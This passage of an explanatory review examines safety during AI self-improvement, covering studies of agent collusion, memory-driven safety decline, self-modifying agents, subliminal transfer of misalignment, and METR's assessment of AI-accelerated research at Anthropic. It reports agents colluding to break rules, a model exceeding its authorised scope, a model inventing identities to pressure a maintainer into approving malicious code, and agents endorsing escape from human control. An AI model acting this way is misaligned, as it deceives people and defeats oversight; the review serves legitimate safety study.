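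The agent solved zero to five easy problems, with its past choices and rewards in the prompt, and then faced hard ones. Two of the models had extra training to use the tool when needed, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, start → round 5 | Accuracy on hard problems, start → round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
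| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

Tool use fell quickly, by 16 points in the first round for the GRPO model and by 22 points between the first and third rounds for the DPO model. The rewards did not favour skipping the tool on hard problems. The agents seem to have carried over a habit that made sense on easy problems, which is a different failure from learning that breaking rules earns reward.

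Han and colleagues blame the lower accuracy partly on the abandoned tool. Something else must also have contributed, because the DPO model lost 9.5 points of accuracy in the first round, when its tool use had barely changed. The percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems, which would give each accuracy figure a standard error of about four points. The small differences in accuracy between models at round five could therefore easily be noise, but the fall in tool use is much too large for that.

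In the group experiment, agents could actually profit by breaking the rule. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B each decided whether to collude, and each could see what the others had done in earlier rounds. In one version, colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if at least four agents colluded and by 0.8 if fewer did. Everyone else's capital stayed the same. Without extra training, 76.8% of agents colluded at this threshold. Training against collusion lowered the initial rate to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO.

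Even a collusion rate of 35.7% was close to a tipping point. If each of the other seven agents colludes with that probability, an agent that joins them succeeds about 48% of the time, just below the 50% it needs to break even. A few early successes make collusion the better choice, and each new colluder raises the others' chance of success. In one run with the GRPO model, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

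The same process can also reduce collusion. If six colluders are needed and each agent joins at the 35.7% rate, a colluder succeeds only 6% of the time. At thresholds of six and eight, early failures discouraged the agents, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the third round. The percentages are consistent with a sample of just seven games of eight agents, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the direction of change is as expected from the payoffs.

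A bargaining experiment gave a more encouraging result. Eight agents negotiated over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Untrained Qwen3-4B agents increasingly failed to push in their assigned direction, and GPT-4.1-mini agents failed more often after about the third round. Agents trained with DPO to keep to their roles stayed steady throughout. The abstract of the paper, which Han and colleagues revised in February 2026, still describes current training methods as a limited defence, which fits the collusion results better than the bargaining results.

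### Harmless experience

In the collusion game, the agents could see that breaking the rule had benefited them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that safety can decline even when every stored experience comes from a harmless task. They gave seven models one of two memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of past tasks, whereas ReasoningBank keeps growing as the agent works. The agents gathered experience on ordinary web or household tasks and then received harmful requests.

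With Agent Workflow Memory, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. The increases ranged from less than 2 points to 14. This could have happened just because the prompts got longer, since models often follow instructions less well in long prompts. To check, the researchers removed ReasoningBank's memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. These are the success rates on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks:

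| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

This is good evidence that the content of the memories caused the rise. Retrieving more of them at once also made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

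Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to what the memories contain. A record of a successful task describes how to do something and almost never includes a reason to stop. Annotators examined cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and traced most of them to general procedures, such as opening a container and placing something inside, or to actions that are dangerous only in certain settings, such as lighting a stove.

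But some of the agents' apparent safety at the start came from their inability to complete the tasks. An attack succeeds only if the agent is both willing and able to carry it out, so a higher success rate can reflect greater skill as well as weaker restraint. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, the annotators attributed 38.9% of the changed responses mainly to better formatting, which let the agent complete a task it had previously failed for technical reasons. On BrowserART, the figure was no more than 17.4% for any model.

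Most of the decline came early, and the agents did not recover on their own. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B completed more than 800 harmless web tasks, and its rate of unsafe outcomes rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or roughly 20 more unsafe outcomes on a benchmark of 657 cases. Because the run tested only one model and the rise was so small, it is better evidence that the problem persists than that it keeps growing.

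The researchers added records from 50 harmful tasks to the memory of an agent built on GPT-4o. When these records included refusals, attacks succeeded less often, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too readily. Records of harmful tasks that the agent had carried out made the agent even less safe.

### Did the agent's own changes cause the failures?

Agents are unpredictable, and the same agent may handle a task safely once and unsafely the next time. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, argue that *Your Agent May Misevolve* shows a general decline without establishing that an agent's own changes caused particular failures. (The prompt-length experiment answers part of this objection for memory, but doesn't trace individual failures.)

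The benchmark compares two versions of a personal assistant. Both can read 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and other data about an invented user, but only one can update its instructions, memory or tools as it works. Each of the 48 sequences has five tasks that encourage the agent to improve, followed by five safety tests during which it can no longer change. For example, an agent might learn that complete answers please its user, then send private medical details to someone who only needed the time of an appointment.

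A failure counts as caused by self-modification if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent that changed itself fails the safety test.
2. The unchanged agent passes the same test.
3. A language model acting as judge links the failure to an earlier change, with a score of at least 4 out of 5.

Across three models, the agents that changed themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 43.9%. The unchanged agents failed none, largely because the researchers started with tests that the unchanged agent had passed, then repeatedly reworded them to look for versions that only the changed agent would fail. The changed agents also completed more of the test tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%.

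A fairer comparison includes all 3,435 versions that the search tried:

| | Unchanged agent failed | Unchanged agent stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Changed agent failed | 591 | 514 |
| Changed agent stayed safe | 242 | 2,088 |

The changed agents failed 32.2% of the time and the unchanged ones 24.3%, so self-modification was associated with a rise of about 8 points, not 44. In 242 cases only the unchanged agent failed, which shows how much chance can affect a single pair of runs. Even 8 points may be too high for ordinary use, because the tests came from a search for cases that would separate the two agents. Many versions were also rewordings of the same test, so the reported p-values probably exaggerate the certainty.

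Kimi K2.5 served as the judge, which is supposed to separate real effects from chance, but it also reworded the tasks and was one of the models under test. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their design can link a failure only to self-modification as a whole. To trace a failure to a particular memory or tool, they would need to compare two agents that differ only in that memory or tool. Running each pair many times would also help.

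Changes to tools led to failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Mistakes like this are hard to notice because the agent's written reasoning can look harmless even when the code is faulty. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning caught about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% after changes to tools.

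### Must safety vanish in a closed society of agents?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, which is that no society of agents can keep improving itself while staying completely isolated and safe. They represent human safety standards as an ideal distribution of outputs, $\pi^*$, and measure how unsafe a system is by the KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from the system's output distribution, $P_t$. In each round, the agents generate a finite sample of outputs, may filter it by their own judgement, and train on what remains. Isolation means that nothing outside the system influences these updates.

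| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An isolated system can't gain information about human safety standards | Proved from the definition of isolation |
| Rare kinds of safe output will often be missing from a finite sample | Proved from random sampling |
| Kinds that are missing become rarer in the next model | Assumed |
| Divergence from the safety standard then grows | Argued for systems in which some safe outputs are already rare |
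| Agents in a real community behave unsafely | Observed in selected posts |

The proof about information shows that

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ is the state of all the agents after round $t$ and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality allows the information to stay the same forever. It also doesn't determine how the agents behave, because a system can make better use of information it already has. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are unsafe and its own filter catches half of them. If training copies the remaining outputs exactly, the unsafe share falls to 5.3% after one round and 2.7% after two, with no outside help. Wang and colleagues' definition of an isolated system permits a filter like this. The filter might wear out in practice, but the inequality doesn't show that it must.

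The paper's measure of safety is also broader than most people's. If the ideal is to give two equally safe answers half the time each, a model that gives one of them 99% of the time has a divergence of 1.61 from that ideal, even though all its answers are safe. The theorem's "safety" can therefore decline only because answers become less varied, much as they do in model collapse. The paper's corollary is only that isolated systems "typically" move away from the standard, which is a weaker claim than the impossibility in the abstract.

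The observations come mainly from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wang and colleagues describe agents adopting an invented lobster religion, agreeing with a call to escape human control, and adding details to a plan to destroy civilisation. These posts show that agents can encourage one another, but a few striking examples can't show how common this is or whether it grew over time. Some of the posts may also be play. In one case the paper calls a collusion attack, the agents who replied to a leaked password-like key sensibly advised replacing it.

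Moltbook is also a poor test of the theorem. The equations describe models that retrain on their own outputs, while agents on a social network can influence each other by adding text to each other's prompts. The network is not closed either, since one of the paper's examples begins with a user urging the agents to overthrow humanity. Wang and colleagues also ran two small isolated systems based on Qwen3-8B and report that the results fit their prediction. The system that updates its weights is closer to what the equations describe. Still, a decline in two systems would not show that every such system must decline.

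### Why failures persist, and how agents recover

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* that a failure can continue even when an outside test detects it. In their experiments, language models repeatedly edited small programs that check whether an action is allowed, usually to make the programs use fewer resources.

In one example, a program checks permission before every action. An edited version saves the result and checks again only when the user's access token changes. It passes every test and runs faster. But if the rules later change so that a manager can withdraw permission without changing the token, the edited version keeps acting on permission that no longer exists, while the original still works correctly. After a change of this kind, 22 of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe, although all had passed all the earlier tests.

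The failures could last because the system ranked programs by their old scores. In 48 longer runs, 22 ended with an unsafe program in use, even though each had a correct one in its archive. When the researchers updated the scores using the new tests, none of the 48 selected programs failed those tests. Three still failed on new combinations of events, so the new tests did not catch every failure.

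The choice of which program to check also matters. When the system checked only the program that the model would edit next, the number of recorded states with an unsafe program in use stayed at 132 of 432. Checking the program about to run reduced that number to zero on the same tests.

Failures can also persist when the rules haven't changed. If the current program and both proposed replacements fail a test, many systems would reject the replacements and keep running the unsafe current program. Zhang and colleagues compared this with returning to the original program, using the same failures and proposals. Returning to the original restored safety in all 14 cases where the current program and every proposed replacement failed, whereas keeping the current program never did. If the rules have changed, the system must also retest the older version and stop if nothing passes.

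Models repaired programs more reliably when they started from the original version than from the failed one. The researchers took 42 failed programs and had models repair them for six rounds, with the same tests and feedback from either starting point. Afterwards, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed program, compared with one when they had edited the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired all its programs either way.

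These safeguards didn't cancel the benefits of self-improvement. In a separate study of 288 sets of runs, systems that used full testing throughout, or returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests, finished with fully correct programs. On average, these programs cost over 43% less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of testing. But every run started from a correct program, and exact tests could determine whether an action was allowed. A personal assistant deciding how much of a medical record to share has no comparably exact test.

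## What do successive model generations at the laboratories show?

The experiments described so far used models that a research group could retrain many times, changing one part of the loop at a time. AI companies now run a larger and looser loop, in which their current models help program and test the next ones. Each round produces a new model generation and takes months. People direct the process, and repeating a round without the model's help would be very expensive.

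The extreme version is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a better one, which then does the same. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this idea was abstract until recently, but companies are now starting to pursue it. How much the small-scale findings matter here depends on how much of the work of building new models is already done by models, and whether their faults can pass to their successors.

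### How much of the work models do

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published several measures of how much AI speeds up AI development. Its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, argues that public benchmarks can't reveal this speedup, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. The report's best-known figure is that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* repeats the 80% figure.

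In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the estimate is partly a self-assessment.

Neither share measures how much faster research has become. If coding took half of a researcher's week and became instant, the researcher could do at most twice as much work in a week. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimated the effect from another of Anthropic's figures, that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. He notes that some of his colleagues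 disagree.

### METR's assessment

The most thorough outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did the work at Anthropic's invitation, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that Anthropic wanted METR to examine the company's August claim that its models had not yet reached a certain level of acceleration. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

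METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in the index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
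| The same, under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of the pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The 1.4 makes the doubling look less secure. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The internal models also matter a great deal. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a reader who saw only the released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

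METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it is much less certain how much AI contributed. It suspects that other factors played a large role in late 2025, and people still make the most important contributions to model training. So the acceleration is mainly evidence about models as assistants, and we can infer little from it about what would happen if they worked alone.

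Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

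Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The result would have been one of the more useful findings for alignment, because METR's doubling measures capability, not whether safety work sped up by the same amount.

### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how these answers could be consistent with a doubling of progress, although the two seem hard to reconcile. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

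In her account, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Growth rates add when two quantities are multiplied, so

$$g_{\text{capability}}=g_{\text{compute}}+g_{\text{methods}}.$$

If compute and better methods each contribute one unit of growth, doubling the total while compute grows as before requires methods to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for the increase in labour is roughly four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

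That is close to 12, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the self-reports are rough and the result depends on the exponent. If progress rose with labour to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling progress would take only about five times as much labour. The model does explain why a company could automate a lot of its research work and see a much smaller change in its results.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

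A model that helps to build its successor may also write some of the successor's training data. Developers can filter that data for harmful content, but Cloud, Le and colleagues found that filtering may not stop the successor from picking up the earlier model's harmful traits. They called this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. They then had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. A program removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, and the researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without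 the owl prompt had no such effect.

The same thing happened with misalignment, a more serious trait. The researchers induced emergent misalignment in a teacher by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it produce lists of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. Misalignment also passed through written reasoning about mathematics problems, even though the researchers had kept only reasoning with correct answers and no visible misalignment. This filtered reasoning closely resembles the training data in STaR.

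The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not an unrelated model such as Qwen2.5. This suggests that the numbers do not contain information about owls that every model could learn.

A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights, and let training move the teacher to $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student also starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

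$$\Delta\cdot\eta J^{\top}J\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. Training the student to copy the teacher's numbers can therefore also move it towards the teacher's animal preferences. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for one small step, but their proof doesn't determine how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps, which is why the experiments matter.

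Because of this condition, the result applies most directly when a company keeps training the same base model, or restarts from it with data from a later version. A new model pretrained from scratch has different starting weights, so this hidden transfer should mostly stop. Visible content can still pass on faults such as a habit of flattering users, and so can bad decisions the older model made in code and experiments. The study used deliberately altered teachers, so it shows that hidden transfer can happen but does not estimate how often it happens in commercial training.

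### Has alignment improved from one generation to the next?

The safety results that developers publish with successive models are hard to compare like rounds of an experiment, partly because a risk rating can depend on more than the model's behaviour. Suppose an older model tries to exceed its permissions in 4% of tests and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while a newer one tries in 2% and succeeds in 60%. The newer model tries half as often, but its successful breaches rise from 0.4% to 1.2% of tests. A rating based on possible harm would get worse even though the model's behaviour had improved. Better monitoring could lower the risk without changing the model.

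A single risk rating may reveal little. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report found that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, and METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns the pace of AI research, while the risk also depends on what the models would do and what safeguards surround them.

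OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer warning sign. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A later generation can reach the end of development with a fault serious enough to stop its release. This doesn't establish that the model was worse aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI might have used a harder test, or both models might have had the same fault, with greater effects in the more capable one.

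Individual incidents are no better as a measure of change. Bot Mutiny describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. To learn whether such alarming behaviour is becoming more common, researchers would need to know how often earlier models behaved this way when given the same tools, time and opportunity.

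Even identical tests would not show what caused a change. Suppose bad behaviour falls from 5% to 3% between generations. New safety data written by people might have lowered it to 1% on its own, while the older model's contribution added two points. The published results would show the improvement but not the harm from the older model's contribution. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes this distinction for gains in general: following successive systems can reveal sustained improvement, but crediting it to a changed improvement process requires a controlled comparison. Between commercial generations, the data, compute, tests and people's decisions all change at once.

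On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the announcement and reports that no particular incident had caused the delay. If the next Claude behaves better, the extra preparation will be one possible reason. The same account describes a new rule under which a newly trained model that advances the frontier cannot work on future models for 14 days, except on safety. This gives people some time to study the model first, though far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

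### Companies that mark their own work

Anthropic decides whether its own models have reached the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra's summary, progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing the research. She reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold. In its stock market filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

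80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it crosses that threshold, so the company has a stake in the wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

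In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey's small sample and overly coarse questions. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR the access that made these reviews possible, but the reviews also suggest that readers shouldn't treat an unreviewed rating from any developer as settled.

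### Models that repair models

Some evidence suggests that self-improvement could help protect alignment as well as threaten it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers, AI systems that do alignment research, had mitigated ten chosen alignment failures. If that ability grows along with other capabilities, each generation could do some of the work of correcting the next.

The result covers only chosen failures, which somebody had already noticed. Noticing a failure is often the hard part, and researchers of any kind can make progress more easily once they have a test that shows whether a fix works. Success on ten known failures gives no estimate of how many unknown ones remain. Fixing one failure may also make another worse, as Lamparth and colleagues found when they used length penalties to remove one bias. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, so a new model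 can start helping with alignment research before people have finished studying its own alignment.

### Conitzer's objection to forecasts

This evidence leaves a wide range of futures possible. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more information. Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound very quickly, whereas in the small loops of earlier experiments most of the gain came in the first few rounds. Conitzer argues that, besides missing data, we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement.

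A simple attempt at one shows the problem. Suppose each generation passes on a fraction $a$ of its faults and adds $b$ new ones, so that

$$m_{n+1}=a\,m_n+b.$$

With $b=1$ and $a=0.5$, the number of faults settles at 2. With $a=1.2$, it grows without limit. Starting from one fault, the next generation would have 1.5 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, and a change in the tests could easily hide that difference. The equation also assumes that $a$ stays fixed, which there is little reason to expect if each generation changes how the next one is built.

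Conitzer also uses game theory to analyse whether one party should start the process when another faces the same choice. An invented example shows why the missing framework matters for that decision. Two companies can each start or wait. If both wait, each gets 6. If one starts alone and succeeds, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both start and both succeed, each gets 5. If any attempt fails, both companies get 0. The attempts succeed or fail independently.

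| Chance that an attempt goes badly | If the other waits: start or wait | If the other starts: start or wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 or 6 | 3.2 or 1.6 |
| 50% | 5 or 6 | 1.25 or 1 |
| 70% | 3 or 6 | 0.45 or 0.6 |

At 20% risk, each company does better by starting whatever the other does, so both start and get 3.2 instead of the 6 they could have had. At 50%, each prefers to wait only if it trusts the other to wait too. At 70%, each does better by waiting whatever the other does. A binding rule would help both companies at 20% and 50% and be unnecessary at 70%, provided both knew which level of risk they faced.
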